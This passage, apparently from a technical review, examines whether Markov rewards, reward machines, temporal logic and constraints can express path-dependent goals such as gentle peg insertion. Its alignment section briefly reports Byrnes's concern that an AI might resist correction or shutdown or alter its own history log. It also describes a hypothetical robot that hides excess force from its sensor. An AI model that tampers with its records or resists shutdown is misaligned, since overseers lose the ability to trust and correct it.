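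This works for timing, because a late robot cannot produce the required final state, but not for force, because a robot could press a part into its slot much too hard and still pass. Sung and colleagues check their scripted training demonstrations for kinematic safety (the safety of the arm's motion), but this check filters the training data and is not part of the success rate.

The results so far cannot show how often successful runs on these tasks would be unsafe, because no run succeeded. Sung and colleagues tested five policies fine-tuned on the original *LIBERO* household tasks, and each scored 0 out of 360. On a secondary score they got between 11% and 13%, mostly for parts that started in place and that the robot had not disturbed. A robot could earn this credit by doing nothing, just as it could keep its violation rate low.

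### Comparing the shapes of paths

Another way to judge a path is to compare its shape with the paths of earlier successful runs, for example by measuring the distance between the gripper's routes. This method requires only a record of where the gripper went, not a list of forbidden events.

If successful runs of a task follow similar paths and failed runs depart from them, an unusual path is some evidence of failure. But the successful runs may be alike only because the policies were trained on similar demonstrations, and other kinds of path may also work. The robot that dropped its peg in order to turn it, for example, succeeded with a very different method.

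A small distance does not show that a path is acceptable, either. One centimetre can be the difference between clearing a pair of glasses and hitting them. Two attempts can also follow the same measured path while applying different forces. Suppose a peg is stuck on the rim of a hole and the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. Moving the target position 0.01 m further into the hole adds 10 newtons of force but leaves the gripper where it is, so only a force measurement would distinguish this attempt from one with the original target.

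Comparing a new path with earlier successes also assumes that those successes were acceptable. In the *SafeStage* tasks with a hazard at the start, 87% of successes were unsafe, usually because the robot moved the target before dealing with whatever depended on it. A new path that closely matched a typical success in those tasks would probably repeat that mistake.

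## Which path-dependent goals a reward function can express

A monitor that tracks a whole run can detect that the robot lifted an open jar. To train a robot not to do this, a designer has to express the requirement as a reward, usually a Markov reward, which depends on the past only through what the state records.

A reward computed from the current state can easily express some requirements on the path. If the state includes a force reading, the designer can subtract a little reward at every step when the force exceeds 15 newtons. A forced peg insertion then earns less reward than a gentle one, even if both finish in the same state. This works because the penalty at each step depends only on the force at that step. Requirements that link one step to another are harder to express.

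### A goal that no sum of step rewards can express

Suppose a laboratory robot picks up a clean or dirty tool and then chooses a clean or dirty tray for it. The tray should match the tool, because in a mixed pair the dirty item contaminates the clean one. Once the gripper closes, it hides the tool from the camera, so the state after the first step does not record which tool the robot holds.

The first reward can depend only on the tool, so it takes one of two values, a_C for clean and a_D for dirty. The second can depend only on the tray, so it is b_C or b_D, with any discounting already included.

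| Tool | Tray | Wanted? | Return without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Yes | a_C + b_C |
| Dirty | Dirty | Yes | a_D + b_D |
| Clean | Dirty | No | a_C + b_D |
| Dirty | Clean | No | a_D + b_C |

The two matching returns and the two mixed returns have the same sum, a_C + a_D + b_C + b_D. If both matching pairs had higher returns than both mixed pairs, the matching sum would be higher, so no choice of the four numbers can rank both matching pairs above both mixed ones.

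The designer can still give one matching pair the highest reward. With a reward of 1 for each clean item, the clean pair earns 2, the mixed pairs earn 1 and the dirty pair earns 0. A robot that learns the optimal policy correctly picks the clean pair whenever one is available. But if only dirty tools are left, the robot earns more by putting one on a clean tray than on a dirty tray, where it belongs.

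Adding one bit of memory, m, to the state solves the problem. Let m be 1 if the robot picked up a clean tool and 0 if it picked up a dirty one. The reward is now 1 if the tray matches m and 0 otherwise, so both matching pairs earn 1 and both mixed pairs earn 0, before discounting. The proof no longer applies because the second reward can now depend on both choices.

The policy may also need the bit m. If a person hands the robot a clean or dirty tool at random, a policy that cannot distinguish the two will put it in the correct tray only half the time. If only the reward program has access to m, it can score these attempts correctly, but the policy will still lack the information it needs to do better.

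### The general result

The tool-and-tray problem has the same structure as an example in a more general proof. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. They consider three forms the task could take.

A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all the others are not. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each one has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. A task can also be an ordering of policies from better to worse, which can leave some pairs unranked. A third option is to order trajectories of a fixed length, which can specify how the robot should reach a goal as well as whether it does. In one of the paper's examples,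 the task is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just get to a subgoal in under twenty.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of these forms, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and do not consider whether a reward would be easy to learn from. Letting the designer choose the discount factor does not remove the problem.

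In one task, a robot moves on a grid, and its state is its position. It must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. A Markov reward cannot express this task because it cannot make the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all the others.

A reward function also can't rank one policy above another if they differ only in what they would do in a state the robot never reaches, because their expected returns are the same. For a robot arm, such a state could be one where a person reaches into the workspace, if nobody does so during training.

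### Testing whether a reward exists

For a small, fully known environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on each state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted.

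Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates these weights for each of them and for every policy outside the set that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses a linear program to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and each neighbouring policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. In the tool-and-tray problem without memory, the largest ε is zero.

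Similar algorithms exist for orderings of policies and of trajectories. All three run in polynomial time, so their running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But this holds only if the reward can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem with finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for it.

The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments. Sometimes none exists, even though the task is expressible in each environment separately. This could matter when training a robot in many simulations with different friction, for example. A larger obstacle in robotics is that the algorithm needs a finite list of states and the exact probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a real arm in contact with a workpiece.

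Abel and colleagues also estimated how often random tasks are expressible. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies have different returns, made more sets expressible. These results suggest that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, so the results don't show how often a realistic goal would be inexpressible.

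In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without entering a fire. Its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not lead into it and waited for a slip to carry the agent onward. The algorithm found a Markov reward for this pair, and Q-learning, a standard learning method, quickly learned an acceptable policy from it. The ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The preference for caution near the fire is about how the agent reaches the goal, but a Markov reward can express it because the agent's current position is enough to tell whether it is next to the fire.

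### The reward hypothesis

These results seem to contradict Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which claims that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, 2023) sets out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

They start with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A Markov reward that matches these preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the classical theory of expected utility:

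- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of C does not change that preference.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Let t be one step, let A and B be two ways of continuing after it, and let u be the utility of a history. The axiom then amounts to

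u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary by step. An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it. The tool-and-tray goal violates this axiom because the robot should prefer the clean tray after picking up a clean tool and the dirty tray after picking up a dirty one.

If only the first four axioms hold, there is still a suitable reward, but it may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after history h as the amount of utility that the step adds:

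r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h)

Over an attempt, these differences add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. A sum of rewards can therefore express any ranking of complete paths that has a utility function. However, these rewards require storing and evaluating the history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a learner or designer with limited memory may be unable to do this.

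The impossibility therefore depends on tying the reward to a particular description of the state. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group in which a richer state resolves the two-state example. For the example with the unreachable state, they instead assume that the designer has no reason to prefer one of two policies if both produce the same histories. This assumption makes sense if the environment never changes, but less sense for a robot that trains in an empty room and later works beside people.

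### When the sensors limit the state

In a simulator, a designer can add almost anything to the state. On a real arm, it depends on what the sensors can detect.

If the sensors detect an event but the state does not record it, the missing information is easy to add to the state. A program can store the highest force so far, the number of failed tries, or a bit that shows whether the gripper has touched the finished surface. It can update each of these from its previous value and the latest reading, so a reward that uses them is Markov in the enlarged state.

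Storing the whole history is much less practical. Even if each of the 300 readings in a twenty-second attempt were only a yes or no, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, and a learning algorithm would see almost none of them. Abel and colleagues give the growth in the number of possible histories as one reason to study Markov rewards. In practice, the designer has to know which few facts about the past matter.

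A reward function with memory still cannot account for events that the sensors never detected. If a forced insertion and a gentle one produce the same images and commands, the designer needs a force sensor to tell them apart.

The extra sensor can be separate from the robot. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the designer observes more than the learner and sends it only a reward. For instance, a force plate under the workpiece could supply a penalty during training. A robot without a force sensor might still learn to push gently if it can infer well enough from its images and commands when force builds up. If it can't, the policy cannot carry out the goal even though the reward expresses it correctly.

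The objection to Markov rewards is therefore still a useful warning about reward design, but it does not show that rewards in general cannot express path-dependent goals. A reward computed from one camera image at a time cannot express many of these goals, however the images are scored. Many methods that learn a reward from comparisons between trajectories have the same limitation because they assume that the reward is Markov.

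### Limits on averages

Some goals remain inexpressible even if the robot remembers everything, because they concern how often something happens across many attempts.

Suppose forced insertions take 60 steps and exceed a force limit in 10% of attempts, while gentle insertions take 100 steps and never exceed it. The designer wants the shortest average time, provided that no more than 5% of attempts exceed the limit. Forcing every peg breaks this rule. Flipping a coin before each attempt to choose the method averages 80 steps and exceeds the limit in 5% of attempts, which the rule allows. The designer therefore ranks the coin flip first, always inserting gently second, and always forcing last.

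No reward can produce this ranking, even one that depends on the entire path. The coin flip's expected return is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. At best, a penalty for excessive force can make all three policies tie. The preference violates what Bowling and colleagues call independence, and they give a similar example.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result about goals that combine several rewards. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimum. A Markov reward can always make a chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But in robotics, training usually stops short of the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

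By this standard, a single Markov reward can replace several only if the designer ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of their expected returns. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold, and ranking policies by their worst return. It also rules out strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. A very large weight on safety comes close, but the combined reward would still favour a faster policy if the added risk were small enough. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse a robot would perform if the designer approximated such a goal with one reward.

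Setting a separate limit on each of several rewards can express more than a single reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such limits can distinguish any finite set of good deterministic policies from any finite set of bad ones, provided that no good policy has the same expected visits to states and actions as a bad one. This takes at most one reward per bad policy.

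In the tool-and-tray problem, suppose a dirty tool scores +1 and a dirty tray scores −1. Without discounting, matching pairs total 0 and mixed pairs total 1 or −1. If the average total must stay between −½ and ½, the two policies that always match pass and the two that always mix fail, without any use of memory. However, a robot that chooses each item by a separate coin flip also averages 0, so it passes even though half its pairs are mixed. The reward with a memory bit would give this robot only half the maximum score.

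### Risk and lost options

A designer may also prefer a reliable result to a gamble with a higher average. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A cautious designer might choose the first, even though the second has a higher expected return of 5.5.

Economists usually represent caution with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer generally cannot apply such a function to the return by writing a new Markov reward on the same states. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An agent that maximizes expected return therefore has the same attitude to risk under both rewards.

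Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this restriction can disappear if the designer considers only the trajectories possible in a particular environment. Their example is a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the path. Adding memory to the state has a similar effect in other environments. If the state includes the total reward so far, c, and a step changes it to c′, a new reward of f(c′) − f(c) will add up to f of the final total, apart from a constant. If f is concave and there is no discounting, the robot becomes cautious.

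Memory does not solve the problem for what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what could have happened as well as what did. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, whether or not the robot ever does. In peg insertion, a designer might want the arm never to push a peg in so far that it can't pull it out. Two insertions could follow the same path with the same forces, but a one-way catch in one of the holes might stop that peg from coming out. If the arm never tries to pull the pegs out, even a complete history doesn't reveal the difference.

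If the designer knows exactly how the environment works, an ordinary Markov reward can rank policies as the modal task does. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. They argue that writing a reward for one known environment defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, since the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible. This objection is weaker in a factory where the same arm fits the same part all day, because engineers could test in advance which positions allow the peg to come out.

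The lucky peg insertion, in which one blind jab happens to fit, raises a similar difficulty. Whether it was luck depends on whether the peg would still have gone in if the hole had been slightly to one side. That depends on the policy as well as the environment, so it falls outside Skalse and Abate's definition of a modal task.

### Other ways to specify a goal

Since no single Markov reward covers all these cases, a designer might look for a more expressive way to specify the objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper settles the comparison for every pair and shows the results in a diagram, with more expressive formalisms higher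 up.

The formalisms in the diagram cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Reward machines, which add a finite memory to track the stage of a task, can express everything that Markov rewards can. Linear temporal logic can express some rankings that reward machines cannot. But a temporal logic formula is only true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order, as Markov rewards can. A designer who wants to rank a gentle insertion above a slightly rough one, and both above a failure, therefore needs more than one formula.

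Another formalism applies a function to a policy's expected return. It can express the goal of making an event happen at least half the time, with no preference for higher rates. Scoring each trajectory and averaging the scores cannot express this goal, for the same reason that it cannot express the 5% force limit.

Some of the differences matter little for manipulation. For example, limit-average reward is the average reward per step over an infinite run, so events confined to a finite opening period don't affect it. This could suit a machine that runs continuously, but nothing that happens in a twenty-second peg insertion would change the average.

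Subramani and colleagues suspect that the formalisms at the top of the diagram are generally intractable to optimise. One highly expressive method combines several expected returns with an arbitrary function, but to reach its full power it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Even a crude model with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need ten million rewards. It therefore makes sense to choose the simplest formalism that can express the goal. For many requirements on a robot's path, a little memory is enough.

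### The same dispute in alignment theory

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar dispute about states and paths. Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future, from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way. He doubts that a powerful AI whose preferences are only about future states would let people correct it or switch it off.

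Byrnes contrasts the goal that humans will eventually be in control with the goal that they will remain in control. A plan that takes power away from people and later returns it could satisfy the first goal but not the second. Similarly, a robot that forces a peg into a hole could satisfy a goal about the peg's final position but not the goal of inserting it without excessive force.

One objection is that states contain records of the past. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about the path can become a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replies that an AI able to alter the logbook would do so, and that if the logbook were perfect, it would be more natural to describe the AI as caring about history. He grants that, under time-reversible physical laws, a ranking of exact future states could in principle encode any ranking of histories. But he considers this a technicality,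 because the ranking of states would be impossibly complicated to write down.

Another critic argues that "humans remain in control" is already a preference about states, because it requires people to be in control at every future moment. The critic and Byrnes disagree partly because they define "future states" differently. Byrnes means what the world is like after a course of action, whereas the critic also includes states during it. A force penalty at every step would count as a preference about states under the critic's definition, but not under Byrnes's.

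The formal results most directly support the objection about records. The memory bit in the tool-and-tray problem is a record with one entry, and the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues generalizes it. Whether a preference concerns states or paths therefore depends on what the state includes. But the theorem of Abel and colleagues shows that Byrnes's distinction still matters for a fixed state that leaves out the relevant history.

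The theorems do not address his worry about tampering, because they assume the record is accurate whatever the robot does. A robot might keep excessive forces out of its log by bracing the gripper so that the load bypasses the sensor.

A further objection is that whether an AI can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone tried, so neither the final state nor the actual path captures it. Skalse and Abate's result on modal tasks supports this. If nobody presses the off switch, the history doesn't show whether it would have worked, just as a completed insertion doesn't show whether the arm could have pulled the peg out.

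## Writing path requirements into the reward

A reward with a little memory can express many requirements on a robot's path. But someone still has to turn a requirement such as "insert the peg without pushing hard" into something a training program can compute.

### Scoring a path with a formula

Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, designed a temporal logic for robot tasks, called truncated linear temporal logic or TLTL. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, such as "force < 15 newtons". Operators then say when a statement must hold:

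- Always A: A holds at every step.
- Eventually A: A holds at one or more steps.
- A until B: B holds at some step, and A holds at every step before it.
- A then B: B holds at some step, and A holds at least once before it.
- Next A: A holds one step later.

Time limits are optional in TLTL, but a related language, signal temporal logic, requires one for every operator. To describe putting a beer in the fridge in signal temporal logic, a designer would have to say how long the robot may take to open the door, and a poor guess could make the task impossible for that robot.

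Since a formula is only true or false of an attempt, TLTL also has a robustness score, ρ. This is positive if the attempt satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The main rules are:

ρ(f < c) = c − f

ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)

ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)

ρ(always A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) at any step

ρ(eventually A) = the largest value of ρ(A) at any step

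Suppose the formula is "eventually the peg is more than 20 mm deep, and always the force is below 15 newtons", and three attempts all end with the peg 22 mm deep.

| Attempt | Depth margin | Force margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, peak force 6 N | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Firm, peak force 12 N | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Forced, peak force 22 N | 2 | −7 | −7 |

The formula separates the forced attempt from the other two, although all three have the same final state. But the gentle and firm attempts tie, because the score depends only on the smallest margin. A designer who wants to minimize force, not just keep it below 15 newtons, needs a different score.

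The table also compares millimetres with newtons. If the designer measured depth in metres, the depth margin would shrink to 0.002 and the first two attempts would receive almost no reward. For this reason, Li and colleagues had to rescale some of their measurements by hand. However, they see an advantage in taking the smallest margin, because it directs learning towards the requirement the robot currently meets worst.

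The program computes robustness once, over the whole trajectory. A hard push at the last moment can lower the smallest force margin, so the score isn't final until the attempt ends. Li and colleagues therefore used a learning algorithm that runs a batch of complete attempts, gives those with higher scores exponentially more weight, and moves the policy towards the heavily weighted ones.

In a test of the method, a real Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread in a toaster. Under the formula, the arm must never hit the table or the toaster, and it must eventually reach the slot. The gripper must stay closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long. For comparison, the robot also learned a second policy, whose reward was a weighted sum of its distance to the slot, its distance from the toaster and the error in its gripper position.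 The policy trained with the formula succeeded in all ten test runs. The other policy failed because it never learned when to release the bread.

The comparison reward also recorded whether the gripper had reached the slot, so a lack of memory does not explain its failure. Li and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the weights, since a large weight on reaching the slot leaves the robot little incentive to time the release correctly. They tuned the weights by hand because they could not search exhaustively on a physical robot, so better weights might have worked. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

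In simulation, the formula had a larger advantage when the task had to be done in order. A three-joint arm that had to visit three points in sequence did considerably better with the formula than with either of two hand-written rewards. When the arm only had to reach one point and avoid obstacles, a well-tuned distance reward worked about as well. However, Li and colleagues measured all the policies by robustness, which favours a policy trained to maximise it.

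### Reward machines

A reward machine uses a finite set of states to divide a task into stages. At each step, detectors check for events, such as the gripper grasping the peg. The machine's current state and the detected events determine its next state, and each transition has a reward. The policy can receive the machine's state as an extra input, like the memory bit for the tool and tray.

A simple machine for peg insertion could have these rules:

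| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gripper holds the peg | Grasped | 0.1 |
| Grasped | Peg lines up with the hole | Aligned | 0.1 |
| Aligned | Peg is fully in the hole | Inserted | 0.8 |
| Start, Grasped or Aligned | Force exceeds 15 N | Rejected | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. If two events happen at once, the force rule takes priority. No rule leads out of Inserted or Rejected. Here is how the machine scores the gentle and forced paths:

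| What happens | Gentle path | Forced path |
|---|---|---|
| The arm picks up the peg | Grasped, +0.1 | Grasped, +0.1 |
| The peg meets the rim | 6 N, stays Grasped | 22 N, Rejected |
| The peg lines up with the hole | Aligned, +0.1 | Stays Rejected |
| The peg goes fully in | Inserted, +0.8 | Stays Rejected |
| Return without discounting | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The forced attempt still puts the peg in the hole, but by then the machine gives no more reward. The robot also can't collect the first 0.1 repeatedly by dropping the peg and picking it up again, because no rule leads back to Start.

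Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, tried reward machines on a simulated arm that used a camera above the table to choose where to pick up or place blocks. They built the machines from demonstrations, using detectors to turn each moment into a list of facts, such as "red block in hand". Each distinct list became a state, linked to the state that came next. They used potential-based shaping to set rewards according to how many transitions remained before the goal.

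In the longest task, the arm had to put three coloured blocks in their designated places. A policy that received both the machine's state and its rewards learned the task well in 2,000 training steps. A policy that received only the rewards took 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate. A policy that received the state but was rewarded only for success never learned the task well.

A simpler task shows that the machine's state helped mainly by making a small visual cue easier to use. The arm had to stack one red block on another. The image already revealed whether to pick up or place a block, since one block disappeared from the table once the gripper held it, but the policy without the machine's state often confused the two actions. When Camacho and colleagues made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held one, this policy learned as well as the one with the machine's state.

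None of these tasks needed memory, because the current image was enough to identify the stage, and none forbade anything on the way to the goal. The experiments are evidence that reward machines can speed up learning, but they don't test whether a robot learns to respect a limit on its path.

### Learning the machine from scored attempts

If a designer can recognise good attempts but can't write down the rules, an algorithm may be able to infer the automaton. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, let an agent explore and stored which sequences of states and actions earned a reward. A standard algorithm then searched for a finite automaton that accepted the rewarded sequences and rejected the others. The agent added the automaton's state to its own state and continued learning.

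One version has been proved to eventually find an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the agent keeps exploring. This version requires checking whether particular sequences earn the reward, so the agent has to try to carry them out.

In one test, a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid earned a reward for picking up fruit only if it had first cleaned every stain. Its actions often failed, and the version with the proof made little progress. Another version, which inferred the automaton from stored attempts, came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent given the correct automaton from the start. At twenty commands a second, 8 million steps would take a real arm more than four and a half days of continuous motion, and peg insertion involves far more states than this grid.

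Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, infer a reward machine without any predefined events or detectors. Their program looks for conflicts, where steps that look the same receive different rewards. Suppose a person rewards a gentle insertion with 1 and a forced insertion with 0. If the last step looks the same in both, something earlier must explain the difference. The program searches for the smallest machine that resolves all such conflicts, starting with two states and adding more if necessary.

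The method found optimal behaviour in four tasks in a simulated office. Searching for machines took a total of 0.1 seconds for a coffee delivery and up to about 12,000 seconds for a patrol of four rooms in order. In another task, the agent could deliver coffee and mail in either order, but the program sometimes learned a machine that recognised only one order. The agent still performed optimally, but a designer who read that machine would wrongly conclude that the task required that order.

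Hyde and Santos also found that the machine is much easier to infer when the agent receives rewards along the way. In a simulated breakfast task, the search took about 4 seconds with separate rewards for each step and 1,103 seconds with only their total at the end. In a harder version, it took 154 seconds with separate rewards, but with only the total it ran for more than 100,000 seconds without reaching a stable solution. This is a drawback for anyone who would prefer to give each peg insertion a single score. The method also assumes a discrete list of states and actions, whereas force and position vary continuously.

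Both methods can save a designer from writing the rules, but someone or something still has to score the attempts, and those scores must take the path into account.

### Penalties and limits

Another way to discourage force is to measure it as a cost, C, separate from the task reward, R. The simplest use of this cost is to subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight, λ, and train the robot to maximise the expected value of R − λC. Constrained reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit, d:

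maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post about AI safety, describes thresholds and weighted combinations as two ways of handling several objectives. The two methods can lead to very different behaviour.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the 60-step forced insertion had a return of 0.55 and the 100-step gentle one had a return of 0.37. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty from the return of any attempt in which the force exceeds 15 newtons.

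| Penalty | Forced return | Gentle return | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | Forced |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Forced |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | Gentle |

A penalty of 0.1 does not change the robot's best choice, because forcing every peg still yields more reward than the gentle method, even with the penalty deducted each time. The penalty has to exceed about 0.18 before the gentle method becomes the better choice.

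That threshold depends on how often the gentle method succeeds. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, its expected return is 0.22, so even a penalty of 0.3 is too weak. This may well happen early in training, when the robot is still learning to be gentle.

A very large penalty causes a different problem. Suppose a careful robot inserts the peg gently in 90% of attempts but exceeds the force limit in the other 10%. With a penalty of 5, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.37 − 0.1 × 5, or about −0.17, so it would do better never to touch the peg.

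Constrained methods commonly adjust the penalty weight λ during training instead of fixing it. They raise λ while the average cost is above a limit and lower it when the cost falls below. Let the cost C be 1 if an attempt exceeds 15 newtons and 0 otherwise, and let the limit be 5% of attempts. At first the robot forces every peg, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.18, a reliable gentle method scores higher than forcing. If the gentle method is still unreliable, λ keeps rising. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of excess force, which is easier to judge than the size of a penalty.

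The best policy forces the full 5% of pegs that the limit allows and inserts the rest gently, for an expected return of 0.375 instead of 0.366. Ruling out forced insertions entirely requires a limit of zero, which a robot that explores by trial and error will probably break many times during training. The limit applies to the policy that training aims for, not to every attempt, so a real arm needs a separate safeguard, such as the force cut-off in the experiment with the star-tipped peg.

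The designer also has to choose carefully which quantity to limit. If an arm pushes with 2 newtons for 99 readings and 80 newtons for one, its average force is only 2.8 newtons, so a limit on average force would miss the 80-newton reading that a limit on peak force would catch.

### What people without AI expertise can specify

Someone who knows how a robot should behave may not know how to write a reward. Rani and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of simple robot tasks, such as moving a suitcase, and asked them to specify objectives that would produce the same behaviour. Participants specified goals by choosing facts that should be true at the end, and rewards by scoring combinations of facts and actions.

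Only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 rewards. The most common mistake was to include an intermediate fact in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. Participants were describing the path in a format that could only express the final state.

This gap disappeared in a follow-up with five participants, whose videos highlighted when facts stopped being true. They got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In another version, where participants scored facts without reference to actions, they got 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. But in the main study, participants spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward and 82 seconds on a goal, and they rated the rewards as more work.

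The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, so these results may not carry over to a real arm. Participants also had a video of the correct behaviour to copy, so the study can't show whether they would have thought of a force limit by themselves. It did not test temporal logic or reward machines.

In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a video of the robot and says in ordinary language what should change, for example that it is moving too fast. One language model, GPT-4o, works out what the comment refers to and plans the reward in stages, and another, o1-mini, writes the code. For the comment about speed, the code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds a threshold. The system trains several policies in simulation with different versions of the code, and the person chooses a favourite.

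Across 116 comments on five simulated environments, the policies had an average success rate of 87%, and people were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. Four sequences of comments also led to policies for a real arm that rearranged cubes. The real-arm policies succeeded in 72.5% of runs after the first comment and 80% after the second.

The success and satisfaction figures measure different things. "Success" means meeting the condition in the generated code, which may not match what the person asked for. The language models sometimes barely changed the old reward in response to an unusually worded comment, so the robot succeeded at the wrong task. The satisfaction figure comes from people who had picked the policy they liked best. Only 66% of those favourites had the highest success rate among the options, so people often preferred a policy with a lower success rate.

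In one real case, the penalty was too weak. A person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The reward penalized opening the gripper, but the success bonus outweighed the penalty, and the policies with high success rates picked the ball up anyway. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target.

The generated rewards also had almost no access to earlier events in an attempt, so people were not supposed to make requests such as "pause 2 cm above the ball, then continue down". The most successful policies for that request paused above the ball and stayed there. A reward machine with a state for "has paused" could express the request, so the restriction comes from the form of the reward code, not from the use of ordinary language.

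### Unforeseen requirements and unreliable detectors

A written reward can only enforce the requirements its designer thought of. The peg machine has no rule about the finished surface, so a peg that scrapes across it with less than 15 newtons of force can still earn the full reward. Similarly, the toaster robot quivered slightly as it moved because its formula did not limit the effort at its joints. Srivastava and colleagues reduce the need for foresight by letting people object to faults after seeing them, but this only works for faults visible in a video.

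Each event also needs a reliable detector. Suppose a force detector gives a false alarm once every 1,000 readings. A gentle insertion with 100 readings then has about a 10% chance of ending in Rejected. If the alignment detector misses its event, a gentle attempt stays in Grasped and earns 0.1, the same as a forced one. The designer could require three high readings in a row before rejecting an attempt, which would remove nearly all random false alarms. But at twenty readings a second, the machine would then miss a sharp knock that lasts less than a tenth of a second.

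Training in simulation avoids much of this difficulty because the program can read contacts and positions directly, as benchmark monitors do. Camacho and colleagues used hard-coded detectors in their simulator. They suggest that engineers could build similar ones for a real robot from cameras and simple force sensors, at least for facts such as whether the gripper holds a block. A policy that takes the machine's state as input would need those detectors both during training and whenever it runs afterward.

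## How preference training treats successful attempts

A designer without reliable detectors can ask people to compare attempts. Someone who watches two peg insertions can often tell which was rougher without choosing a force limit or writing a rule. A reward model trained on many such preference pairs can learn to score new attempts. This should suit path-dependent goals, because people can judge the whole attempt. But software now creates many of the pairs, often by checking only how far each attempt got.

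### What a comparison teaches

The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each attempt a score, r, and assumes that a judge prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.1 gives about 75%. When the judge prefers A, the training loss for the pair is

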